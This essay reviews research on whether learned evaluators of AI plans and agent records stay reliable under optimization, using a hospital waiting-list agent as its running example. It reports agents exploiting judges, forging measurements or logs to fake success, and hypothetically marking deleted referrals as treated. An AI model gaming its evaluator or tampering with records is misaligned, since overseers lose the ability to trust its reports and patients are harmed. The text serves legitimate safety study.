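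Si and colleagues compared the reviews written before and after execution. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One called the result "pretty hard to predict" and said the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After execution, almost all reviewers discussed the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs.

Some proposals called for resources that were missing or impractical to use. One AI idea relied on a dataset of ethical dilemmas that doesn't exist. Six others promised evaluations by human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic grading to save time and money. For one of these six, a reviewer had praised the planned work with native speakers as a possible major contribution. These replacements don't explain the overall result, because excluding the six ideas only changes the AI ideas' average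 loss in effectiveness from 1.88 points to 1.92.

### How a model had filtered the ideas

The fall in scores would be a direct example of what critics predict if a system had searched hard for ideas that impress reviewers. The ideas came from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, an earlier study by the same researchers (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). Their agent wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the distinct ideas in pairs over five rounds, and each win earned an idea a point. The 49 top-ranked ideas formed one set, and the study's first author picked a second set of 49 by hand from the agent's ideas. Seventeen ideas were in both sets. A model or a person had therefore selected every AI idea before reviewers saw it.

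The search was mild, since the model kept an average of seven ideas from about 200 on each topic, or the top 3.5%. On the scale that Gao and colleagues used for optimization pressure, this is about 3.4, compared with 5.9 for choosing the best of 1,000 candidates. The agent also received no training on the reviewers' scores.

Claude also predicted the reviewers' judgments poorly. It could tell accepted from rejected conference papers 71.4% of the time. But when Si and colleagues tested whether it could tell the research ideas reviewers had put in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter, it was right only 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. On the same test, one half of the reviewers agreed with the other half 56.1% of the time. Filtering ideas with Claude therefore can't have raised the reviewers' scores much.

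### Lucky scores and fooled judges

Scores can fall after selection because of regression to the mean, even if nothing misled the judges. Any noisy score is partly luck, and plans chosen for their high scores tend to have had good luck, so they tend to score lower when measured again. In exploitation, the plans have some feature that makes judges reliably overrate them. One way to tell the two apart is to have new judges score the selected plans before anyone carries them out. If the first scores were high by luck, the new ones will tend to be lower, but a feature that misleads experts in general will probably mislead the new judges too.

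The reviewers in the 2024 study were new judges in this sense, because the ideas were selected using Claude's ranking rather than the reviewers' scores. If Claude ranked some ideas too high by chance, that could not have inflated the scores the reviewers gave.

Luck could also have affected which ideas people carried out. The two full sets of AI ideas averaged 5.48 and 5.57 for expected effectiveness, but the 24 that people carried out had averaged 6.00. All 49 human ideas averaged 5.10, and the 19 that people carried out had averaged 4.83. If these differences were entirely luck, accurate reviewers would have given the AI ideas that were carried out about 5.5 and the human ones about 5.1. The AI ideas ended about 1.4 points below that, and the human ideas about 0.3 below. The AI ideas' scores would then have dropped about 1.1 points more than the human ideas' scores, instead of 1.8, so luck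 of this kind could explain roughly two fifths of the extra drop.

The rest looks like real overrating of machine-written ideas. It occurred without strong search, since nothing had optimized the ideas against these reviewers. However, developers do train language models on people's preferences in general, which may teach the models to write proposals that appeal to people. Hospital managers who compare an agent's plans with their own could likewise overrate the agent's plans before anything optimizes those plans against their judgments.

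The study can't show whether more search would make the overrating worse, because it didn't compare ideas selected more and less strongly.

### Training a planner on graded plans

Goel and colleagues applied much more search when they trained their 30-billion-parameter planner against a frozen copy of itself, but nobody carried out its plans. Experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's plans. A score of 8 means the plan has only minor mistakes and someone could mostly follow it.

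The experts also compared the plans on separate questions, and the trained model did better on some than on others.

| Question | How often experts chose the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

In the experts' view, then, training made the plans more thorough but harder to carry out.

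The judge's scores also became less reliable late in training. Goel and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, regrade the plans as training went on. After about 120 steps, the frozen judge's scores kept rising but Claude's did not. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the judge's scores. The frozen judge also rated the plans as increasingly economical in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less so.

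Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100 for their main results. The experts saw only that version and the original model, so there are no human judgments of later versions. Claude's judgments are an imperfect substitute. When a panel of three frontier models, including Claude, made the same comparisons as the experts, its agreement with them was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

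To stop plans from growing longer, Goel and colleagues limited the final plan to 750 words but put no limit on the model's private reasoning. A plan that exceeded the limit lost a full point of reward, as much as a perfect rubric score could earn. The limit prevents padding with extra length, but a model can still fill the 750 words with impressive details.

Another result from Goel and colleagues supports the optimists. They trained a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model with and without a penalty for moving away from the original model. Claude judged that the plans satisfied 23.3% of the rubric items with the penalty and 29.7% without it. More optimization pressure gave better plans here, at least according to a judge that wasn't used in training.

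The experts' preference is weaker evidence about real results, because they were predicting which plan would lead to better results, and reviewers in the execution study got the same kind of prediction badly wrong for AI ideas. Language models wrote both plans in each comparison, so a general bias toward machine-written plans would mostly cancel out. However, training made the plans look more thorough, so a bias toward thorough-looking plans would remain.

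*PaperGym* addresses a different weakness in such rewards. If a rubric item repeats something in the question, a model can satisfy it by paraphrasing the question. According to a language model that checked the rubrics, 31.3% of the items in Goel's machine-learning data could be satisfied this way, compared with 3.7% of PaperGym's. Some repetition is deliberate, though, because a good plan should respect the constraints in the question.

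Training on PaperGym's data raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks from 33.7 to 38.6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the specific rubric items for the training data and scored the answers on all the benchmarks, so the improvement may partly reflect that model's biases. Nobody carried out these plans either. Both projects take their rubrics from published papers, so a plan can score well because it resembles what one team did. These scores can't establish how a different plan would turn out.

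### Forecasting experiments before running them

Other researchers ask language models to predict a plan's result instead of judging whether the plan is good. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers and asked models which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models at the time did no better than guessing. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on newer pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models, with pairs from 724 public leaderboards.

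Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, had models compare finished programs instead of ideas, and gave them a report on the data the programs would learn from. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) describes ForeCritic, a model trained on real runs to predict which of two programs will perform better. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five recent models predict how much a proposed change would alter a program's score.

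| Forecaster | What it had to predict | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five human experts | Better of two published ideas (45 pairs) | 48.9% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 | The same 45 pairs | 64.4% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 | Better of two published ideas (1,585 pairs) | 77% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 | New, unpublished idea against an existing method (33 pairs) | 63.6% |
| Language models with a data report | Better of two programs (18,438 pairs) | 61.5% |
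| ForeCritic | Better of two programs (12,438 pairs) | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Whether a change would help or hurt (269 changes) | 82% |

The 33 unpublished pairs matter most because the ideas came from the execution study and no model could have had access to the results. The trained GPT-4.1 got 21 of them right. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence. Always predicting that the new idea will lose might also score well if most new ideas fail.

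Wen and colleagues checked whether their system relied on superficial features. They had a language model suggest features that distinguished the ideas the system preferred from the others, and kept 289 for testing. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it didn't. For one feature, having a mechanism tailored to a specific problem, the figures were 80.6% and 62.0%. They describe the system as generally robust, which is fair for ideas that people wrote for other purposes, but a planner rewarded by the system could learn to add such features to bad ideas. Wen and colleagues suggest using the system as a reward model, but they didn't train a planner against it.

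The programs in Bansal and colleagues' study came from eight past machine-learning competitions. The researchers asked three models to propose and carry out changes that would raise the score in half of the cases and lower it in the other half. Forecasts by the best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variation in results overall, 94% for detecting toxic comments, and 39% for recognizing dog breeds. The models that both proposed changes and made forecasts weren't noticeably more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were, which is good news for systems that plan and judge with the same model. But the test compares models with one another, so it can't detect a mistake that they all make.

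We can use these figures to estimate how useful the forecasts would be for choosing which ideas to run. If forecasts and results follow bell curves, picking the idea with the highest forecast yields, on average, √*R*² times the gain from picking the best idea, where *R*² is the share of variation explained. For Opus 5.5 this is √0.49, or 70%. The same calculation for the reviewers' scores of AI ideas in the execution study gives about 17%, though forecasting the outcome of a three-month project is harder.

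However, the bell-curve assumption excludes the rare, badly overrated plans that critics worry about, and a test on 269 changes would probably miss them.

Bansal and colleagues also found that every model underestimates large changes. When a change actually improved the score by two units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Someone who selects by forecast needs the reverse relationship, which is how large the actual change is on average for a given prediction. Dividing the 0.49 by the fitted line's slope of 0.61 shows that each extra unit of predicted improvement corresponds to about 0.8 units of actual improvement. For Kimi K3, the weakest forecaster, the figure is about 0.6. The ideas with the highest forecasts would therefore tend to improve the score by less than predicted, even if none of them exploited the forecaster.

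### Letting forecasts decide what to run

Several groups have built agents that use such forecasts to search for better programs. Zheng and colleagues built one that predicts which candidates are promising, then checks its predictions by running programs. It reached its results six times as fast as agents that ran every candidate, and its final results were 6% better.

A weak forecaster can make results worse. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, a fast selector that was correct on about 56% of pairs lowered the final score of all three agents that used it. One possible reason is that pairwise accuracy gives the same weight to misjudging two mediocre programs as to discarding the best one. ForeCritic's accuracy also fell, to 71.5%, on pairs where it had seen neither program during training, which matters because a search produces new programs.

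In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), giving forecasters knowledge from earlier experiments in the same environment raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, with the same number of selections. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts everything a program will print, including error messages, and uses the model's confidence to decide when to actually run the program.

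These agents combine a learned evaluator, a search and real execution. Neither the execution study nor Goel's training combined all three. But their search is much weaker than long training against a frozen evaluator, and a program computes the true score, usually within hours.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that carries out research ideas automatically and uses the measured results as reward, instead of scores from a learned evaluator. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that evolutionary search guided by such results beat best-of-n with the same number of samples. Reinforcement learning raised the average result but not the best one. So a planner may fail to find exceptional ideas even when its reward is the real result. The same failure under a learned evaluator therefore wouldn't prove that the planner had exploited the evaluator.

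### Joining the two halves

To link optimization against an evaluator to real-world outcomes, a study could train a planner against a frozen evaluator and save copies of it during training. In Goel's experiment, one copy might come from step 100 and another from well after step 120, when the judges had begun to disagree. The researchers would draw plans at random from the original model and each copy, because choosing only the best-looking plans would reintroduce the selection effects that the study is meant to measure. People who didn't know which model produced each plan would carry them out.

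New experts would also score each plan beforehand, to separate luck from features that fool experts in general. A second planner would train on real results, as a control. Two teams would independently carry out some of the plans, because *TasteVal* (2026) warns that correct implementations of the same description can produce different scores. This may be a small problem for precise ideas. When Bansal and colleagues had two models carry out the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result with both models.

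Such a study would have to be much larger than the one by Si and colleagues. Their figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points in the effectiveness of ideas after execution. With that much variation, a study would need about 100 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 points, which is what they found between their two groups. At 103 hours per project, even two groups would take about 20,000 hours of skilled work. Automated execution would cost far less for machine-learning programs, so researchers could start there, with many more plans and much longer training.

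## Can evaluators judge long records of action and their consequences?

An evaluator could avoid forecasting by waiting for a record of what an agent did and what happened afterwards. It would no longer have to predict, for example, whether a Saturday clinic will find nurses. This would considerably strengthen the optimists' case, at least for training, provided that evaluators can judge such records reliably.

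Suppose the hospital's agent manages the waiting list for a year, and a judge then reads the whole log. The judge could fail in three ways. First, the judge may overlook the one line among thousands that shows the agent deleted 900 referrals, or may read it and not hold it against the agent. Second, the log may show only that the agent "reviewed" 900 entries, so even a perfect reader couldn't tell what happened to the patients. Third, the agent may have falsely marked all 900 as treated, and the judge may trust the record. A better reader would solve only the first problem.

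### Misreading the record

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how well evaluators judge such records. Each of its 1,171 pairs contains two records of agents attempting the same task with the same software tools. The evaluator has to pick the better record, so guessing gets 50%. About 70% of the records come from ordinary runs by several models. The researchers made the rest by planting mistakes. For example, they changed what the agent told the user in a good record but kept its tool calls and their results the same.

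Language models supplied most of the labels. A panel of them scored each record from 1 to 5, the researchers discarded cases that remained ambiguous after a further review, and another model had to confirm which record in each pair was better. Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs and mostly agreed with each other. Their agreement suggests the comparisons have fairly clear answers, but the labels are still opinions about the records, and nobody measured the consequences separately.

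The best evaluator, Qwen-Plus, picked the right record 70.0% of the time, and a reward model with 70 billion parameters did so 69.2% of the time. GPT-5 was best at telling good refusals of unsafe requests from bad ones (84.8%), but it got only 45.8% on the 73 pairs from the hardest planning tasks with several user requests. With so few pairs, that is about what guessing would give.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. No single record in the benchmark is much longer than 30,000 tokens, so inputs of that length seem to combine both records in a pair. Few pairs can be that long, because records average about 6,500 tokens even in the longest category. Accuracy follows a different pattern when length is measured in conversation turns instead of tokens.

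| Turns in the record | Language-model judges | Reward models that score one record at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The judges did slightly better on the longest conversations than on the shortest. The amount of text, or having to compare two long records at once, may lower their accuracy more than the number of steps does. The reward models don't have to make that comparison, but their accuracy was close to chance on the longest conversations. The longest record has 64 turns, which is very short compared with a year of running a waiting list.

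Wang and colleagues found that in long conversations, judges often failed to penalize a safety violation at the end if many harmless and successful turns came before it. In one of the benchmark's conversations, about computers in a clinical setting, the user asks for ordinary troubleshooting help for a long stretch, then requests a script to get around a rule that makes supervisors swipe a badge every 60 seconds. The agent should refuse, and if it doesn't, its earlier helpfulness shouldn't count in its favour. The researchers found this pattern by reading examples in a category of only 51 pairs, and they give no rate for it. But it is the mistake that would matter most in the hospital, where an agent might do eleven months of good work before deleting the referrals.

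Judges also made mistakes that a policy could exploit. They tended to reward unnecessary tool calls, apparently because they treated activity as helpfulness, and they gave credit when an agent retried a failed action without changing anything. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original one. An agent trained against such a judge could learn to take unnecessary actions, much as Goel and colleagues' planner learned to write longer plans.

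Mediocre evaluators can still be useful under mild search. Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt tasks from another benchmark four times each, asked an evaluator to choose one attempt, and scored the choice with that benchmark's own program. Random choices scored 49.3 points, Qwen-Plus's choices scored 55.1, and perfect choices would have scored 61.5, so Qwen-Plus achieved nearly half of the possible gain. Picking the best of four applies very little optimization pressure, about 0.6 on the scale Gao and colleagues used, so this result doesn't show whether the evaluator would stay reliable in a long training run.

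### Seeing how an action turned out

Later events in a complete record can show what an earlier action was for, an advantage that these comparisons don't isolate. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* with six models in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents operate through text commands. Some of its tasks have steps that must come in a fixed order. For example, to put a heated mug on a table, the agent has to heat the mug first.

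The models were bad at doing steps in the right order when they had to act. JEV, a commercial model that returns choices and scores instead of text, completed 70.8% of tasks whose two steps could be done in either order, but only 14.7% of those with a fixed order. When it had to heat a mug and then put it somewhere, it often put the mug down cold, because placing it was the easier part of the goal. When the researchers removed the placing step from the goal, JEV usually chose the right action, so it could choose the right actions to heat a mug.

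Liu and colleagues then took successful recorded runs that had started from one of these tempting situations and asked the same models whether the first action had helped. JEV's average score for these actions was 0.41 when it saw only the record up to that point and 0.59 when it saw the whole run. All six models gave higher scores when they saw the whole run.

This could simply mean that the models scored every action higher when the run had gone well. The researchers checked by comparing actions within the same run. JEV scored actions that achieved part of the goal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing when asked whether each action had helped, but only 0.05 higher when asked whether the task would succeed. Seeing the consequences therefore helps a judge assign credit, but only if the question is about the action and not the final result.

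One run shows how a judge's assessment can change. The agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back in the cabinet.

| What JEV saw | Score for putting the cold mug away | Score for opening the microwave |
|---|---|---|
| The record before the action | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus the action's immediate result | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| The whole run | 0.60 | 0.76 |

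Showing JEV the immediate result made its judgement worse. This is relevant to the proposal that Barnett accepted, in which a model would judge whether the immediate results of an agent's actions were good. It is only one run, but it illustrates how that kind of feedback can favour a step that has to be undone later. JEV gave the premature step a fairly high score even when it saw the whole run.

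Liu and colleagues also used JEV's scores to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, keeping JEV frozen. They checked the policy's success with the environment's own rules.

| Reward | Success in ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Final result only | 72.8% |
| Final result, plus "Will the task succeed?" (whole run) | 69.3% |
| Final result, plus "Did this action help?" (record so far) | 78.3% |
| Final result, plus "Did this action help?" (whole run) | 82.9% |

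On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the best version raised success from 56.8% to 71.4%. This is good evidence that a model can give useful feedback on actions it would not have chosen itself. However, the reward always included the true final result, which limited how much a policy could gain by fooling JEV. The runs also had at most 30 actions.

The need for a true final result is a problem for longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by scoring individual steps. It warns that the scores used to train agents and the scores used to test them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. ALFWorld avoids this because a program can check whether the heated mug is on the table, but no such program exists for the hospital.

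Hindsight also doesn't help managers decide whether to approve a plan, because there is no record to judge yet. They could use a model to forecast one, but mistakes in the forecast would then affect the judge's evaluation. Hindsight could improve the next plan, but this requires training on finished runs. The ALFWorld training used about 19,200 runs, while the hospital would finish one a year.

### Checking what the record leaves out

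Even a complete log contains only what somebody chose to record. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for agents that operate computers through the screen. A computer's state includes files, databases and memory that a screenshot may not show, so a judge that looks only at screenshots may lack the facts it needs.

An evaluator can get some of those facts by checking directly. In an example from *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a user asks a phone agent to take two photos. The screenshots from the run don't show whether the phone saved them, so even a careful person couldn't tell whether the agent had succeeded. ProRe uses a language model to work out what should be true if the task succeeded and write a small checking task, such as finding the newly taken photos. A second agent carries out that check on the phone, and the language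 model compares what the second agent found with the record of the original run.

ProRe judged more than 3,000 runs for which benchmark programs supplied the right answer. It was correct 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best method that only read the record, which cut the error rate by nearly half. It cost about six cents per task.

For an evaluator under search, the most important errors are failed runs that it accepts, because search can select them. Calculating from a breakdown of one set of runs, we find that the evaluator accepted about 16% of failed runs when it read only the record, and the standard version of ProRe accepted about 7%. When the evaluator used a generic question to choose what to check, it accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes, and overall accuracy hardly improved.

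On one benchmark, checking a task was easier than doing it. The same agent succeeded at 66.7% of the checks and 53.6% of the original tasks, and the checks took fewer than half as many steps. This supports Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it, though the agent still failed a third of the checks.

Dai and colleagues also worked out what happens when an agent keeps retrying until the evaluator approves. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *c* the evaluator's accuracy, which they assume is the same for successes and failures. With unlimited retries, the chance that the approved attempt really succeeded is

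*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

If the agent succeeds half of the time, 93.7% of the attempts approved by an evaluator with 93.7% accuracy are successes. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, that share falls to 44%, so most approved attempts are failures. With 88.4% accuracy, it is 29%. A more accurate evaluator therefore helps a lot, but it can't make approval trustworthy on tasks the agent rarely completes. This fits the critics' view that evaluators fail on hard goals, and it happens even if the agent never learns anything about the evaluator's mistakes.

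An agent trained against ProRe might learn what it checks, but Dai and colleagues left such training to future work. For example, if the check is whether two new photos exist, an agent could pass by photographing the inside of a pocket. Whether that counts as success depends on what the user wanted the photos for, which the check doesn't cover.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, apply a similar idea to long written answers. Their reward model searches outside documents for evidence before choosing the better of two answers. For training data, they had a language model answer each question with and without a reference document, and treated the answer written with the document as better. On new pairs made the same way, the 7-billion-parameter version of their reward model was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a similar model trained on the same data without search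 tools. On two outside benchmarks, though, it averaged 78.5%, almost the same as the 78.1% of an existing reward model without tools. Looking things up seems to help mainly when the judgement depends on facts the model doesn't already know.

OpenReward's approach could be useful before a plan runs, though it doesn't inspect the results of an agent's actions. An evaluator with access to the hospital's staff rota could find out that no nurses are free on Saturdays, but it could not look up how many patients would later come to the clinic. After the plan has run, an evaluator like ProRe could trace what happened to each deleted referral, as long as the agent hadn't altered the records the evaluator needed.

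### When the agent has changed the record

Christiano and colleagues raised this problem in 2021 with an imaginary vault in which a thief leaves a fake picture in front of the camera. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned it into an experiment with four datasets. Each example has several measurements that are supposed to show whether a good outcome occurred. In the "trusted" examples, the measurements are always right. In the untrusted examples, all the measurements are sometimes positive even though the good outcome did not occur. The task is to identify these false successes without seeing the true answers for any of the untrusted examples.

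One set is a literal version of the vault, written as short programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, and some lines of code try to protect it while others try to steal it. Three measurements cover how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the list. In a fake success, the stealing code swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and other code fakes the shine measurement and the printed word.

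Another set contains stories that GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. An auditor looks at the bank's website, telephones the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories the AI makes the money, and in others it forges the website and the transactions instead. A third set uses ordinary software tests. A function that should add two numbers but merely doubles the first one will pass if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. (The fourth, about properties of edited text, is more artificial.)

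Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements. They then tried several ways to extract signs of forgery from the model's internal computations, as in the proposal for the vault's "reporter". For one method, they trained on examples in which the measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests that somebody tampered with only some of them.

That method beat simple baselines on the diamonds, the stories and the edited text. On the stories, though, it did far worse than a nearly perfect classifier trained on the true answers. Some baselines rated the fake successes above the real ones. On the software tests, no method did much better than the baselines. So a model can often detect some sign of tampering, but not reliably enough for an evaluator that will face strong search.

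The method that learns from disagreement also needs tampering that partly fails, because an agent that always forged all of the hospital's records consistently would give it nothing to learn from. In this early experiment, the researchers wrote the tampering themselves or had GPT-4 write it. No agent learned to tamper to get a higher score, so the results don't show how often training would produce such behaviour or how subtle it would be.

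More recent work has had agents attack actual judges. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) reports that agents could fool a judge that inspected all their files, for instance by altering their own logs or planting an innocent explanation of what they had done. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) tells its verifier to treat everything in an agent's record as untrusted evidence and never to follow instructions it finds there. This protects against hidden commands such as "mark this as a pass", but less against false statements, because the verifier can use only the evidence it receives.

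Tampering remains a risk with environment checks, because ProRe's second agent inspects the same phone the first agent has just used. An agent that controls the hospital's database could change the entries a checking agent would look up. The evaluator needs some evidence that the agent can't alter. For the hospital, someone could phone a random sample of patients who left the list and ask whether they had been treated.

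Suppose 10,000 patients left the list during the year, and the agent had falsely marked 900 of them as treated. A random sample of 50 patients would include at least one of the 900 about 99% of the time, if everyone answered. If the agent had falsely marked only nine, the same sample would include at least one of them about 4% of the time. Independent checks on a small sample can therefore expose widespread falsification, but would usually miss a rare harm, even a serious one.

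## Would failures be noticed in time to correct the evaluator?

If people keep correcting an evaluator during a training run, it only has to withstand the search between corrections, rather than all the search in the run, as a frozen evaluator must. So optimists can accept much of what critics say about search and still expect a good result, as long as people notice failures early enough to fix them.

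### The argument from repeated correction

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that even very capable learned systems have flaws that an opponent can exploit. FAR.AI had helped train an opponent for KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of their games. The post rates the risk of exploitation as high when a learned evaluator supplies the reward, because training then rewards the system for exploiting the evaluator. It says people can correct a reward model while training continues, but the system may exploit the model faster than they can correct it, or learn to trick them.

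Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that if a policy discovers a kind of answer that the reward model overrates and starts to produce more of them, some will turn up among the answers that people compare. People mark them down, and the reward model learns from the new labels and stops overrating those answers. The policy may then find another kind of answer that the reward model overrates, and the cycle repeats.

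In Greenblatt's view, the reward model only has to capture people's preferences about what the current policy does, and each round of feedback makes a little more optimization safe. In terms of the earlier bound, the largest error *e* has to be small only over plans that the current policy is likely to write. Poor robustness then just means that developers need more human feedback. Greenblatt expected the extra feedback to be manageable, because larger models seem to learn from fewer examples and companies have commercial reasons to improve the method.

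Adam Gleave, who wrote the post with Euan McLean, accepted much of this for ordinary training with human feedback. He said that, at worst, the policy would keep switching from one trick to another, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. He was less sure how many corrections would be needed. The number might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task if the reward model learns something general from each correction, but exponentially if people have to correct most tricks one by one. For example, suppose a plan can have any combination of 20 suspicious features. An evaluator that learns about each feature separately needs about 20 corrections, while one that has to see every combination needs about a million.

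Gleave also thought that current success might not last. He argued that today's feedback mostly steers a model toward things it already knows how to do. Developers who want superhuman performance will have to train for much longer, he said, and he doubted that people could supply fresh judgements fast enough.

### What repeated correction needs

People can correct the evaluator only if they can see the errors. Greenblatt acknowledged that his argument requires that the AI can't fool the people who give feedback. This condition usually holds when someone compares two chat replies, but it may not when they compare two forty-step hospital plans. Gleave pointed out that people can't offer corrections when the material is too complex for them to judge.

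Feedback also has to arrive before the policy moves beyond the range where the evaluator is reliable. In the research-plan experiment by Goel and colleagues, the frozen judge's scores diverged from a stronger model's after about 120 training steps. If the hospital's evaluator stayed reliable for the same number of steps, and each correction had to wait a year for results, developers could safely run only about 100 steps a year. They could correct it sooner by asking experts to read the plans, but those corrections would contain the experts' forecasting errors.

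Finally, people must be able to undo the mistakes, or at least tolerate them. Greenblatt said explicitly that he meant low-stakes training, where no single error does much harm. For high stakes he described a different safeguard, an evaluator that filters actions before they happen and never gives a very bad one a decent score. That evaluator would have to be right the first time. In the hospital, developers can restore last month's version of the agent in minutes, but that doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose cancer has spread in the meantime.

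### When bad outcomes look good or arrive suddenly

Jenner and Treutlein argued in 2022 that repeated correction could fail in two ways. People might drift slowly into a world they wouldn't have chosen because they don't notice outcomes getting worse. Or methods that work well up to some level of ability might fail abruptly and irreversibly beyond it.

The first kind of failure produces no complaints to learn from. If the waiting list shrinks every month, managers have little reason to have the evaluator's judgements corrected, and may even add the results to its training data as examples of success. One of the two authors suggested in a later comment that pursuing an imperfect measure could improve real outcomes for a long time and then make them worse. Years of improvement would give people little information about where the decline begins.

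People may notice a sudden failure at once and still be too late to prevent harm. Suppose a hospital's agent has only been able to propose changes to the waiting list, and the evaluator has learned from many rounds of feedback on those proposals. If the hospital then lets the agent edit records directly, the first serious mistake may affect thousands of patients before anyone reviews it.

Jenner and Treutlein were less worried about errors that arise because a system hasn't seen enough examples of what people want, since these tend to be obvious and developers can hold the system back. Gleave raised a harder case, in which rewarding bad behaviour for a while builds up some part of the system that works against people's interests. He didn't know whether later corrections would remove that part or train it to hide better. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect such an effect from temporary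 exploits.

### The cost of seeing one failure

How quickly people notice failures depends partly on how many plans they can check. Let *p* be the share of selected plans that fail, and suppose that auditors pick *n* of these plans at random and carry them out. The chance that they see at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For this to reach 95%, *n* must be at least

log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*)

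which is roughly 3/*p* when failures are rare. The last column below uses 103 hours per plan, the average time that researchers spent carrying out an idea in the study by Si and colleagues.

| Share of selected plans that fail | Audits needed | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 30,800 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 308,500 |

The middle row comes to about 17 years of work for one person, at 1,800 hours a year. Working in parallel, 299 people could finish in a few months. But a hospital plan would cost far more than a machine-learning experiment, and a hospital can't try 299 plans side by side on the same patients.

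The table also assumes that auditors recognize every failure they check. If they miss half, the number of audits in the middle row rises to 598. If the failures look like successes to everyone who checks them, or if the agent has falsified the records, no number of audits is enough.

Targeted audits can be much cheaper. Suppose a warning signal flags 5% of selected plans, and that half of all failures are among them. With an overall failure rate of 1%, the rate among flagged plans is 10%, so auditors need to carry out only 29 of those, about 3,000 hours of work. (The system would have to write about 580 plans to supply them, but writing plans costs little.)

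The warning signal won't reduce the number of audits needed if it misses the same failures as the evaluator. Suppose only one in every hundred failures is among the flagged 5% of plans. The failure rate among flagged plans is then 0.2%, and auditors need to check 1,497 of them, five times as many as if they picked plans at random. Search could easily cause this if developers also train the planner to avoid the warning. Auditors should therefore still check some plans at random, even when the signal has worked well before.

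Random audits are more likely to catch common flaws than rare ones. A policy that has learned a trick for raising its score tends to use it often, and if 60% of selected plans share a flaw, auditing four at random gives a better than 95% chance of including at least one that has it.

After someone notices a failure, the evaluator still has to be corrected. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 bad answers to a reward model's training data to make it harder to exploit. If 1% of plans failed, collecting 1,000 failures by random audit would mean carrying out about 100,000 plans. A person who understands one failure might instead write a general rule against it, provided their explanation is right.

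### Evaluators updated during training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated correction directly on short texts, which take little effort to check, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They ran four rounds. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a gold model provided labels in place of people. In each round, the researchers trained a new reward model on the gold model's labels for the latest policy's answers, then optimized a policy with 410 million parameters against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

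Correcting the evaluator helped a lot. In the first round, the gold score eventually fell below zero, but by the fourth it stayed positive even when the policy had moved just as far from its starting point. Keeping the labels from every round worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method tried.

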